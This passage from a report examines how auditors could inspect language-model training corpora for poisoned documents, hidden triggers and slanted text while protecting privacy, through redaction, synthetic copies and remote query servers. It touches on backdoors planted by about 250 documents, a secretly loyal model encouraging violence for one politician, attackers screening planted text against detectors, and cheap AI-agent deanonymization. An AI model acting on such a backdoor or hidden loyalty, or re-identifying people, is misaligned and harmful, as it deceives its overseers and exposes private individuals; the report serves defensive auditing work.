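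They also warn that the tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find. A user who searches infini-gram for a person's name can retrieve up to 10,000 tokens of each document that mentions it. The text in these corpora was already public, but the same search over private chatbot conversations would let an auditor look up anyone named in them.

### A thousand false alarms for each planted document

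These search engines need a phrase to look for. To find an unknown trigger, an auditor would need a detector that judges every document, and any such detector makes mistakes. Two numbers describe its performance. Recall is the share of bad documents that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are bad. If a corpus has *P* planted documents and *N* clean ones, and the detector has recall *r* and wrongly flags a fraction *a* of the clean documents, then:

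precision = *rP* / (*rP* + *aN*)

In the corpus of 260 million documents with 250 planted, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean documents raises about 260,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 250 planted documents, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The table shows how the share of correct flags changes with the false-alarm rate, again assuming the detector misses nothing.

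| Clean documents wrongly flagged | False alarms in 260 million documents | Precision | False alarms in 15 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2 million | 0.005% | 300 million |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 0.1% | 15 million |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 1% | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 49% | 15,000 |

The AI monitor in the loyalty experiment gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample of 100, an error rate of roughly 2 per cent. That estimate is based on only six mistakes, and conversations differ from web pages, but a monitor with anything like this error rate would be useless on a pretraining corpus. False alarms are much less of a problem in post-training data. If 90 of 100,000 examples are bad, a detector with a 0.1 per cent error rate raises about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags are correct.

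In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images and videos in its AI training data. Amazon had flagged them by hash-matching, using what a spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold" (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that human reviewers had since checked all 1,098,047 flags from 2025, confirming 4,376 and finding that the other 99.6 per cent were false.

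Nearly all the flags were wrong because real abuse images were so rare, not because the detector was wrong about most files. Amazon had scanned "billions" of items, so the error rate on clean files was probably below 0.06 per cent, which is better than the 0.1 per cent in the example.

### The privacy cost of a false alarm

If a person has to read each flagged document, every false alarm also reduces the privacy of anyone the document mentions. Reading 260,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take one person about 13,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. A large company could easily afford that, but for each planted document, the reader would see more than a thousand that had nothing wrong with them.

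The flagged documents may contain more personal information than average, because text that looks out of place could include a private message that someone pasted onto a public page, a badly scanned medical form or a conversation with a distressed user. A false alarm can also have consequences outside the audit. Amazon sent all of its flagged files to NCMEC as suspected child abuse before its reviewers had examined them, and later withdrew 1,093,671 reports.

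A second AI model could sort the flagged documents before any person saw them, although it would discard some of the planted ones too. An auditor can also choose a stricter threshold and accept lower recall, because one planted document is enough to show that an attack took place. If the detector then caught only 4 per cent of the planted documents but wrongly flagged only 0.001 per cent of the clean ones, it would still find about ten of the 250, and people would have to read about 2,600 clean documents instead of 260,000. If the ten shared a trigger phrase, an exact search could then find the others.

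This approach works only if at least a few planted documents stand out. An attacker with a similar detector could test each document before planting it and discard any that the detector flagged.

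## Can names be removed and the corpus handed over?

Deleting the names and handing over the rest would be the simplest way to let outsiders audit a training corpus, but people in it might still be identifiable. The developer would do the work once, and the auditor could then run any search or detector on the text. Insurers, internet companies and governments have released personal records with the names removed, and outsiders have repeatedly put names back.

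### How a nameless record leads to a person

A direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, points to a person by itself. A quasi-identifier is a set of details that each fit many people but together fit only one or very few. Re-identification means connecting a nameless record or text to the person it concerns. The usual method is linkage, or finding the same quasi-identifier in a second source that contains names.

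Sex, postcode and date of birth are often enough to identify a person even when names are removed. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) illustrates this with the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations, but the list held only 54,805 voters, so a voter was often the only one with a particular combination. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that the combination was unique for 87 per cent of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63 per cent.

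Sweeney had bought the voter list for 20 dollars to test a release of medical data. The commission that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees had given researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, and had sold a copy to industry. The commission believed the data were anonymous, but the records included each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the voter list shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those three, only Weld lived in his postcode.

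The Weld case is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the list covered only about 55 per cent of Cambridge's population, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's details. He puts the chance that none did at 62 per cent. News coverage removed that doubt, because Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis.

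Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, is to blur or delete details until every combination of quasi-identifiers in the data occurs at least *k* times. To apply it, the publisher has to know in advance which details an outsider could look up.

### Searches, films and medical bills

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. This is the well-known case closest to a training corpus, because the data was free text. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes in a particular housing development, and for several people called Arnold. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a New York Times report that these searches led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL withdrew the file within days and apologised,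 as iTnews reported in *AOL user identified from search records*, but other people had already copied it.

Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68 per cent.

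A few facts can be enough to identify a record because each one rules out most of the others. If each fact fits a fraction *q* of the wrong records, and the facts are independent, about *Nqᵐ* wrong records out of *N* will fit all *m* facts. With 480,189 records and *q* equal to one in ten, eight facts leave an average of 0.005 wrong records. A collection a thousand times larger would need three more facts for the same result.

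Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found two very strong matches but could not confirm them. One man's private ratings suggested his political and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed. The case also exposed the weakness of k-anonymity, because any film could help identify someone and Netflix therefore had no short list of details to blur.

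The Australian health department took more precautions. In August 2016 it published the medical and prescription bills of about 2.9 million people, 10 per cent of the population, from 1984 to 2014. It had encrypted the identity numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague first decrypted the doctors' numbers, which led the department to withdraw the data. They then showed that patients could be identified without decryption, by matching the records with known facts about them (*Health Data in an Open World*, 2017).

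Teague first searched the data for herself. It included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those were in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample, but she would have been easy to find if she had been. The team then wrote 43 queries from public information about people such as politicians and footballers. Seven queries returned a unique match, and the team thinks three or four of those matches are correct.

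Blurring the dates further would not have helped much. More than 55,000 mothers in the data were unique based on their children's birth dates. Shifting dates by up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 of them unique. A 90-day shift would have left more than 9,000 unique and seriously harmed research on pregnancy. Australia's information commissioner nevertheless found that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) disputes that finding.

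### AI does the detective work

The attacks on the Netflix and Medicare data relied on columns of dates and codes. Identifying people from free text required someone to read it and follow the clues, as the reporters did with the AOL searches. The labor involved protected most people, but with AI models the work now takes far less.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. These resemble the user conversations in some training corpora, since in both a person describes their work to a chatbot. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had an AI model search the web for the publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the matched publications were theses,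 which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson repeated the consent point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*. Li notes that the interviewer also told participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". In any case, most of the people in a training corpus never agreed to any release, so the consent argument does not cover them.

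Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) measured the same ability on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system summarises what each account reveals about its owner, searches for similar profiles, has a model choose among the closest ones, and makes a guess only when its confidence is high enough. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and recall is the share of people found. To be able to check the guesses, the team either took people who had publicly linked their accounts and removed the links, or split one person's posts into two profiles.

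| Matching task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of a Netflix-style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | close to 0% |

In a separate test on the open web, an AI agent tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from only a description of each. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and usually made no guess for the others. The test cost one to four dollars per user.

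These recall figures are probably too high for the average person. People who link their accounts publicly may also share more details than most, and the tests in the table always included a true match. In the film-forum test, recall was higher for users who had discussed more films in both places. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3.1 per cent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more.

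Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify scientists in the Anthropic interviews. They believe they identified 9 of 33, but they had no answer key to check against. Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers in *AgentDoxx*. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, and had a model write a fictional interview with each, based on facts from the person's web pages. They then removed direct identifiers and asked AI models in 15 configurations to name the interviewee. The best five configurations were right 47 to 48 per cent of the time.

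The models also suggested many wrong names. In the six strongest configurations with web search, only 18 to 45 per cent of all suggestions were right, but 89 to 97 per cent of those the models rated as high-confidence were right. Counting only high-confidence suggestions, one of these models, Kimi K3, still found about two people in five.

Without web search, three models that anyone can download named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. An auditor working offline with such a model could therefore still re-identify people, even by accident.

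### How much redaction helps

Wen and Li then tested several kinds of redaction on 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one model had solved. The table gives the share of interviewees the models named correctly in each of 12 configurations.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average success | Most successful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75% | 97% |
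| Software masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62% | 85% |
| The same, then a model rewords the text | 1.50% | 46% | 66% |
| A trained model finds and removes identifying passages | 2.64% | 35% | 56% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% | 57% |

Masking names, the standard practice, protected people least. Models identified people from ordinary phrasing, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. The stronger treatments halved the average identification rate, although some models treated the false details as transcription errors and still named the right person.

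Redaction works better on structured records than on web pages. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched names in news stories to hospital records. They found a unique match for 28.3 per cent of the names in Maine and 34 per cent in Vermont. When they redacted the records to a standard in US health privacy law, the rates fell to 3.2 and 10.6 per cent. Washington State tightened its release of hospital data after *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reported a 43 per cent success rate with similar matching. Those records had fixed fields that an official could delete or blur, which web pages lack.

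There is still little evidence on real text with the names removed. Li's six matches and the nine from Lermen and colleagues rest on the researchers' own judgement. When Wen and Li ran their attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, the model gave a confident answer for 124, but for 60 of those it had only found the published data set. After repeated runs, the researchers accepted 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent, which they could not confirm either. The rates for the fictional interviews were much higher, but the people in them have an unusually large presence online. Even among these people, the models confidently identified 51 per cent of the professors on average but only 6 per cent of the actors.

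A low rate can still mean many people. If 3.4 per cent of the conversations in a corpus of ten million user conversations were identifiable, that would be 340,000 conversations. Wrong matches also do harm, because they attribute one person's words to another. Culnane and colleagues at first thought they had found a senator's medical record, because he was known to have had tuberculosis, which is rare in Australia. National figures then showed four tests for men of about his age in his state in those months, and the record turned out to be someone else's.

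### Is web text public already?

Much of a pretraining corpus comes from web pages that were public when they were crawled. One could argue that an auditor who receives a page that is also in Common Crawl learns nothing new, so the page's author loses no privacy.

The counter-argument is that people lose a protection when scattered text is collected. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity", meaning that identifying someone is possible in theory but too expensive to do to everybody. Their attack used only public posts, and the harm came from combining them. A collected copy also preserves pages that people have since deleted.

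For public web text, though, most of that harm has already happened. Common Crawl is free to download, infini-gram lets anyone search billions of its pages, and the AI agents in these experiments used ordinary web search. Giving an auditor another copy adds little harm, except where the developer's own crawler collected pages that are no longer available elsewhere.

Private material is riskier to release than public web text, and releasing the two together increases the risk. In the Netflix case, ratings that people had published under their own names made it possible to identify ratings they had kept private. If a corpus holds users' conversations alongside their blogs, forum posts and staff pages, anyone who received all of it could look for matches without needing outside data. A developer could therefore release the public web text with little redaction, but it should not hand over the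 conversations with redaction as the only safeguard.

### What the auditor loses

Redaction also removes evidence. In the secret loyalty experiment by Lamerton and Roger, the auditors most needed the name of the politician the model favoured. With names masked, someone reading the poisoned conversations would still see an assistant encouraging violence, but could not tell that it always did so on behalf of the same person. If the software also masked company names, the reader could no longer tell that the passages praised Citroën over Renault.

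A trigger could disappear in the same way. Presidio, the tool Wen and Li used to mask names, mistook random strings of digits for identity and account numbers in the CommonPool audit. An attacker's trigger could be such a string or an unusual name. Rewording the text would destroy any trigger that depends on an exact phrase, and false details could point the auditor to the wrong beneficiary.

The amount of text involved makes this a serious problem. If masking names altered the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues poisoned at the same rate as it altered the interviews, it would change about 2,600 times as much text as the attacker had planted. Better methods would hinder the auditor at least as much, because they target distinctive passages, which are also what anyone searching for an unknown trigger looks for.

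One compromise is to replace each name with the same code wherever it occurs, so the auditor can see that thousands of documents favour "Person 5182". But AOL similarly gave each user a number, and that number linked Thelma Arnold's searches together. Another compromise is to mask the names of private individuals and leave those of politicians, companies and governments visible. That would keep the names of most of the likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, but an attacker could still use a private person's name as the trigger, and the software would need a way to distinguish public figures from private individuals.

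It would be better for the developer to run the auditor's detector on the original text and then redact only the documents it flags. If it flagged about 2,600, as in the earlier example of a strict detector, staff could redact them by hand and restore a name when the auditor gave a reason for needing it. But the auditor would no longer hold the corpus, and would have to trust the developer to run the search properly.

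## Could a synthetic copy stand in for the real corpus?

A synthetic copy would give an auditor a whole corpus without anyone's real text in it. The developer would train a generator on the real documents, use it to write new ones with similar patterns, and give those to the auditor. Statistical agencies have used artificial records in this way since the 2000s and have measured how far researchers can trust them.

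### How agencies make artificial records

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed fully synthetic data in 1993. According to the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), his method treats everyone outside a survey as a respondent whose answers are missing. The survey agency fits a statistical model to the real answers and uses it to fill in the missing ones. It then publishes a sample of the filled-in records, excluding the real respondents.

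In the same year, Roderick Little proposed partial synthesis, which replaces only some of the values. An agency might replace the sensitive answers, the identifying details, or only the records of the people most at risk. This keeps more of the original information but protects people less. Wen and Li in effect applied partial synthesis to text when they replaced identifying details in interviews with false ones, and many interviewees remained identifiable.

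The best-studied example is the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which the US Census Bureau first produced in 2003. It imitates a confidential file that links answers from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) to tax and benefit records for about 783,000 people. The current version, from 2018, is fully synthetic. The Bureau built it one variable at a time, using each invented value to help predict the next. For example, a model might predict a person's earnings from their age, education and previous year's earnings, and the software would then draw a random value from the predicted range. The Bureau repeated the process to make four files so users can see how much their results depend on the random draws.

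In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, Stanley and Totty (2024) ran the same analyses on the synthetic and the confidential files. The results typically differed by 8 per cent for descriptive figures such as means and medians, and by 24 per cent for regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others. The synthetic estimate had the same sign as the real one 79 per cent of the time and led to the same statistical conclusion 63 per cent of the time.

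Stanley and Totty report in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* that half of the typical regression error came from a single analysis, of disability insurance. Without that analysis, the typical error falls to 12 per cent. They regard their results as a minimum for what synthetic data can achieve, because methods have improved since 2003.

Two of their findings matter for an audit. The synthetic file missed real relationships much more often than it showed false ones. Of 94 regression estimates, 31 lost a relationship that was significant in the real data, while only two showed one that the real data did not support and two reversed a relationship's direction. The synthetic file also failed almost completely when the researchers combined it with outside data, because the models were built without that data and could not preserve its links to the survey. An auditor would often want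 to make a similar comparison, such as checking a corpus against a list of known propaganda sites.

### Checking a result against the real data

The Census Bureau does not expect anyone to rely on the synthetic file alone. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page strongly urges researchers not to publish results until staff have validated them on the confidential file. The process has four steps:

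1. The researcher applies for access and downloads the synthetic files.
2. The researcher writes the analysis and corrects it until it runs without errors.
3. Census staff run the same code on the confidential records.
4. Staff check the output for disclosure risks and email the results they approve.

Simple, clean code can get through validation in seven business days. Much of the work is manual, and the Bureau limits how much output it will validate for each project. *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated alternative that adds noise to every result. Researchers have a limited privacy budget, which they can use to get more results or more accurate ones.

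With a verification server, a researcher can check how well a synthetic result agrees with the real data without seeing the real result. Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues (2018), in *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data through Synthesis and Verification*, tried the whole sequence on the personnel records of 3.5 million US federal employees. They made a synthetic version of the records, with 29 variables covering 24 years, and used it to estimate how much less each racial group earned than comparable white employees. They then used the server to check whether each real gap was larger than 1 per cent.

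To answer, the server divided the employees at random into 50 groups and ran the regression on each group's real records. It counted the groups in which the gap exceeded 1 per cent, added random noise to the count, and converted the result into a score between 0 and 1. Each employee belonged to only one group, so each could change the count by at most one, which a little noise can hide. The team then ran the regression on all the real records to check the server's answer.

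| Employees | Pay gap in synthetic data | Server's score (near 1 means a real gap above 1%) | Pay gap in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 2.8% | 0.99 | 4.0% |
| Black men | 2.1% | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Hispanic men | 1.4% | 0.99 | 2.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native men | 0.6% | 0.76 | 1.9% |
| Black women | none | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The synthetic data understated every gap in the table. Among the men, the relative error was largest for American Indians and Alaska Natives, the smallest group, for whom Barrientos and colleagues say accurate synthetic data is hard to create. In the synthetic data, black women's pay caught up with white women's after 2000, but in the real records black women fell further behind. The server detected this serious error, giving the synthetic trend a score of 0.14.

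Verification answers can leak personal information too. McClure and Reiter (2012), in *Towards Providing Automated Feedback on the Quality of Inferences from Synthetic Datasets*, considered a server that reports exactly how closely the real and synthetic results agree. An intruder who knows every value in the real data except, say, one person's income can calculate the agreement each possible income would produce and find the one that matches the server's answer. The attack works even when the question is only about an average. Few intruders know so much, but this worst case is why Barrientos and colleagues added noise to the count. Lin and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates*, point out that such noise limits only the additional leak from the server. Most synthetic files have no comparable privacy guarantee of their own.

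### Generating text instead of tables

For text, the generator is a language model. The usual private method starts with a model already trained on public data, then fine-tunes it on the confidential documents. During fine-tuning, the software limits how much any one document can change the model and adds random noise to each update. This gives the finished model a differential privacy guarantee, which also covers any amount of text it later generates.

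The noise added to protect privacy makes the synthetic text worse. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the texts were at least 77 per cent shorter and at least 9 per cent less grammatical, with at least 10 per cent less variety in their word pairs. They were also less useful for training software to recognise a book's genre or a person's cause of death.

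*SynBench* (2025) measured a similar loss. On PsyTAR, a set of patient comments about psychiatric drugs, synthetic text from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.4 for usefulness without privacy protection. The score fell to 43.1 with a privacy budget of 4 and to 35.6 with a budget of 0.5. Larger models usually wrote more useful text when there was no privacy protection, but not consistently when there was, so using a bigger model may not prevent the loss.

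Methods for generating private synthetic text are improving. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) compares several private generators with a privacy budget of 1. One of its data sets consists of peer reviews from a 2026 AI conference, which appeared after the tested models were released, so the models could not have trained on them. The paper's new method produced the text closest to the real documents in all four combinations of data set and model, and the most useful text in three. But these results only rank it against other private methods, and each method produced only 2,000 samples. Copying the 260-million-document corpus from the earlier example would take 130,000 times as many.

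A large developer could generate enough text for a synthetic copy, since the K2 Team already trains on trillions of tokens of model-written text. The copy's contents are the harder problem.

### What happens to 250 planted documents

Suppose that 250 of the 260 million documents are planted, and that a perfect generator produces each kind of document exactly as often as it occurs in the original. A synthetic copy of one million documents would have a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one planted document, the same as a random sample of that size. A real generator will do worse. To get about 250 planted documents, the developer would have to generate a copy as large as the original.

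Since 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, a generator trained on the same corpus without added noise might well learn the backdoor too. But because the trigger was rare in the training data, the generator would rarely write it unprompted, and an auditor reading the output would usually see only ordinary text.

A generator that reproduced rare planted documents would also reproduce rare details about real people. If it kept a phrase that occurs in one document in a million, it could also keep the name of someone with a rare illness who appears just as often. To prevent this, developers would have to train the generator to learn general patterns and ignore details that only a few documents share, but then the synthetic copy would leave out the planted documents too.

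Planted content usually repeats across documents, while many private facts appear only once, so a generator could in theory keep only what occurs in at least 100 documents. That would protect a person mentioned on a single page, but not a crime victim whose name appears in hundreds of news reports. An attacker could also avoid repeating a phrase by using a situation as the trigger instead. If a phrase does occur in 100 documents, counting it in the real corpus is more reliable than relying on a generator to reproduce it.

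A synthetic copy cannot preserve some of what auditors look for. Hash-matching would find no known abuse images because the files would be new, and a made-up password would not open a real account. Any hidden signals of the kind Gisler and colleagues studied would come from the model that wrote the copy, not from the one that wrote the original data.

### The evidence on unusual records

The best-known test of this trade-off, *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), used tables of personal records. An attacker who knows a person's record receives 1,000 synthetic records and must guess whether that person was among the 1,000 people in the original data. To prepare, the attacker trains generators on similar data, with and without the person's record, and learns to tell their output apart.

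The researchers scored people's protection on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they are as exposed as if the real data had been published and 1 means the synthetic data doesn't help the attacker. Randomly chosen people scored close to 1 with all three ordinary generators. The researchers also tested five unusual patients from a Texas hospital data set, such as people with very high bills. Under the simplest attack, four of the five scored below 0.8 on average, and one patient scored almost 0 with one generator.

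Two generators with differential privacy gave better protection, although Stadler and colleagues first had to correct the software, which had been reading details such as the highest value in a column directly from the private data. The protection made the synthetic data significantly less useful. The researchers also found that nobody could predict which features of the original a synthetic data set would keep. An auditor who failed to find something in the copy would therefore learn little about whether it was in the corpus.

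Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*. They found that the game made the attacker's task too easy because the people outside the original data included no comparable outliers. When they added some, the attacker did much worse. They also attribute the private generators' apparent failures to the design of the game rather than the software. In their tests on the Texas data, synthetic data balanced privacy and usefulness better than the version of k-anonymity that Stadler and colleagues had used.

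The reply makes synthetic data look safer for unusual people, but not more useful for finding unusual documents, because more privacy still meant less accuracy. In *Synthetic Data – what, why and how?*, Jordon (2022) likewise describes outliers and improbable events as particularly hard to include without endangering privacy. The official data also fits this pattern, since medians in the SIPP Synthetic Beta were more accurate than means, which depend on extreme values. All these tests used tables. Direct evidence on planted text is scarce, and the closest experiment studied rewriting.

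### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. They inserted four kinds of poison into web documents that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

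| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

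The paraphrasing removed almost everything that depended on exact characters and kept about two thirds of the claims. An auditor with only the rewritten text would see many of the harmful answers, but usually not the trigger that connected them.

Paraphrasing changes the text much less than generating a new corpus does, because the model rewrites each original paragraph to keep its meaning. But it offers no privacy guarantee, and in Wen and Li's tests, reworded interviews often still contained enough to identify the speaker. A generator with a privacy guarantee would protect people better, but there is little reason to expect it to keep more of the planted material than a paraphrase does.

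### Measuring a slant

A synthetic copy is more promising for detecting slanted text, which does not depend on exact wording and may be spread over many documents. If 1 per cent of a corpus praises one company, a perfect generator would produce about 100 such documents in every 10,000. If only two thirds of the claims carried over into the copy, the auditor would still find about 67, enough to detect the slant but underestimate it.

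An auditor who finds a slant in a synthetic copy can't easily tell whether it came from the corpus or the generator. The generator learned from other data before it was trained on the corpus, and it may have biases of its own. It might weaken a slant in the corpus by rewriting partisan text in neutral language, or add a slant the corpus doesn't have. An auditor could compare the copy with text the same generator produced before it was trained on the corpus, but a difference would show only what the generator had learned, not how much of the corpus was slanted.

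A verification server could answer the question from the real corpus. The developer would divide the corpus into 50 parts, run the auditor's slant detector on each, and report a noisy count of the parts in which more than 1 per cent of documents favoured the company. This would work much like the pay-gap test, except that a person mentioned in many documents could affect several parts. A synthetic copy might suggest what to ask about, but the auditor could request this count without having seen one.

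### Mock data for writing audit code

Synthetic data is therefore most useful as mock data, on which auditors can write and test their code before anyone runs it on the real corpus. Barrientos and colleagues recommend the same approach to researchers, who can learn how a complicated file works, decide which questions it might answer, and correct their mistakes without using the secure system.

Mock data only needs to match the corpus's file formats, languages and document lengths, and to include the faults that make programs crash, such as broken characters and empty files. The developer could use pages from Common Crawl for the web portion and have a model write sample user conversations from a description of the format. If that model was never given the real conversations, its output could not leak them.

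Auditors could also add 250 poisoned documents to the mock corpus and run a detector on it. Because they would know which documents were poisoned, they could measure the detector's recall directly. They could repeat the test with different triggers to see which kinds the detector misses.

False alarms are harder to estimate with a synthetic copy, because generated text may be tidier than real text. If the strict detector from the earlier example raised false alarms ten times as often on real text as on mock data, staff would have to check about 26,000 clean documents instead of 2,600. The developer should therefore run the detector on a sample of the real corpus first and report the number of flags before anyone reads the documents.

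Testing code on mock data also makes it fail less often on the real corpus. Mendonca and colleagues list error messages as an unsolved problem for their validation server, because researchers need them to correct their code but the messages can reveal confidential information. In an audit, an error message that quoted the line on which a program failed could show the auditor part of someone's private conversation.

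## Can auditors question a corpus without seeing it?

Auditors could test their code on mock data, then have the developer run it on the real corpus and return only the results. Statistical agencies have offered services like this for more than twenty years. An audit could cover every document without outsiders reading any of them. But the results can reveal what individual records contain, sometimes when someone combines answers that each look harmless.

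### Table servers and job servers

A table server is the simplest kind of remote query server. The user picks categories, such as age and region, and receives a total or an average for each combination. DRAGoN's *The present and future of confidential microdata access*, a report on a 2021 workshop for statistical agencies, central banks and academics, describes two ways to keep the tables safe. The agency can blur the underlying records and then allow any table, or it can leave the records intact and allow only combinations of categories it has judged safe. Nobody checks each table by hand, so the software needs strict rules, such as a minimum number of people behind every figure.

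A remote job server runs a program that the user has written, which allows much more complicated analyses. Some accept only commands on an approved list. Others accept everything except banned commands, which gives researchers more freedom but relies on the agency to foresee every dangerous command.

The longest-running job server is LISSY, which belongs to LIS, a data centre in Luxembourg that holds household income and wealth surveys. Registered researchers submit programs in one of four statistical languages and usually get their results within minutes. Software checks each program before it runs and each result before it goes out. In Stata, for example, LIS bans commands that list records, delete files or browse folders. It also forbids tables that count how often each exact value of a continuous variable occurs, since an exact income may belong to a single household. If a program looks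 suspicious or its output is unusually long, a staff member reviews it.

OpenSAFELY does similar work with the records of family doctors in England. The Bennett Institute (2025) at the University of Oxford, which runs it, describes the process:

1. The researcher writes the code, tests it on dummy data and posts it on a public website.
2. The code runs automatically in the data centre where the records already are.
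3. The researcher views the summary tables and graphs in a secure environment and asks for some of them to be released.
4. At least two trained people check those results before they leave.
5. A public log records who ran what, and when.

OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to withhold any count of seven or fewer and to round the rest to the nearest five. The limit used to be five, but a published "5" could then only mean six or seven, because researchers had already withheld anything smaller.

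Both services depend on people as well as software. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a guide for statistical agencies, warns that checking takes a lot of time because researchers often try several versions of an analysis before they find a good one. The agency can't tell in advance which version will matter, so it has to check them all. Auditors looking for something they can't yet describe would probably need many versions too.

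### The trial on a language model's training data

This approach has had one direct trial on a language model's training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, acted as the developer and hosted the data. Its partner was OpenMined, a non-profit that makes PySyft, free software for running outsiders' code on private data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how the evaluator asked whether the data contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The partners chose these as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

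The data set held over 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages from a public collection called Falcon-RefinedWeb. The partners added material from OpenOrca, a public set of example instructions and answers, and from a private UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) collection that had a lot of information about the three agents.

The evaluator studied mock data, wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and then submitted it to EleutherAI for review. In PySyft, the data owner can approve a program or ask for changes. After approval, the program ran on the real documents.

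The program ranked documents by a standard keyword score known as TF-IDF. In its simplest form, the score for a word in a document is:

score = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(total documents / documents containing the word)

A document therefore scores highly if it often uses a word that is rare elsewhere. The evaluation flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator, who never saw the documents.

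| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search for "subtilis" worked well, probably because people write the name in fewer ways than the other two. For "RSV", about eight of every nine documents returned were irrelevant. The abbreviation has other meanings, including the Revised Standard Version of the Bible. All three searches missed some relevant documents, many of them about laboratory products. Searching by meaning rather than keywords might have worked better, but EleutherAI and OpenMined wanted to test the procedure, not find the best search method.

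The procedure worked. An outsider ran a program of its own on training data it could not see, and learned something about the contents. But the trial was much easier than a real audit would be:

- The evaluator knew which words to look for. The trial did not include an unknown trigger or a slant spread over many documents.
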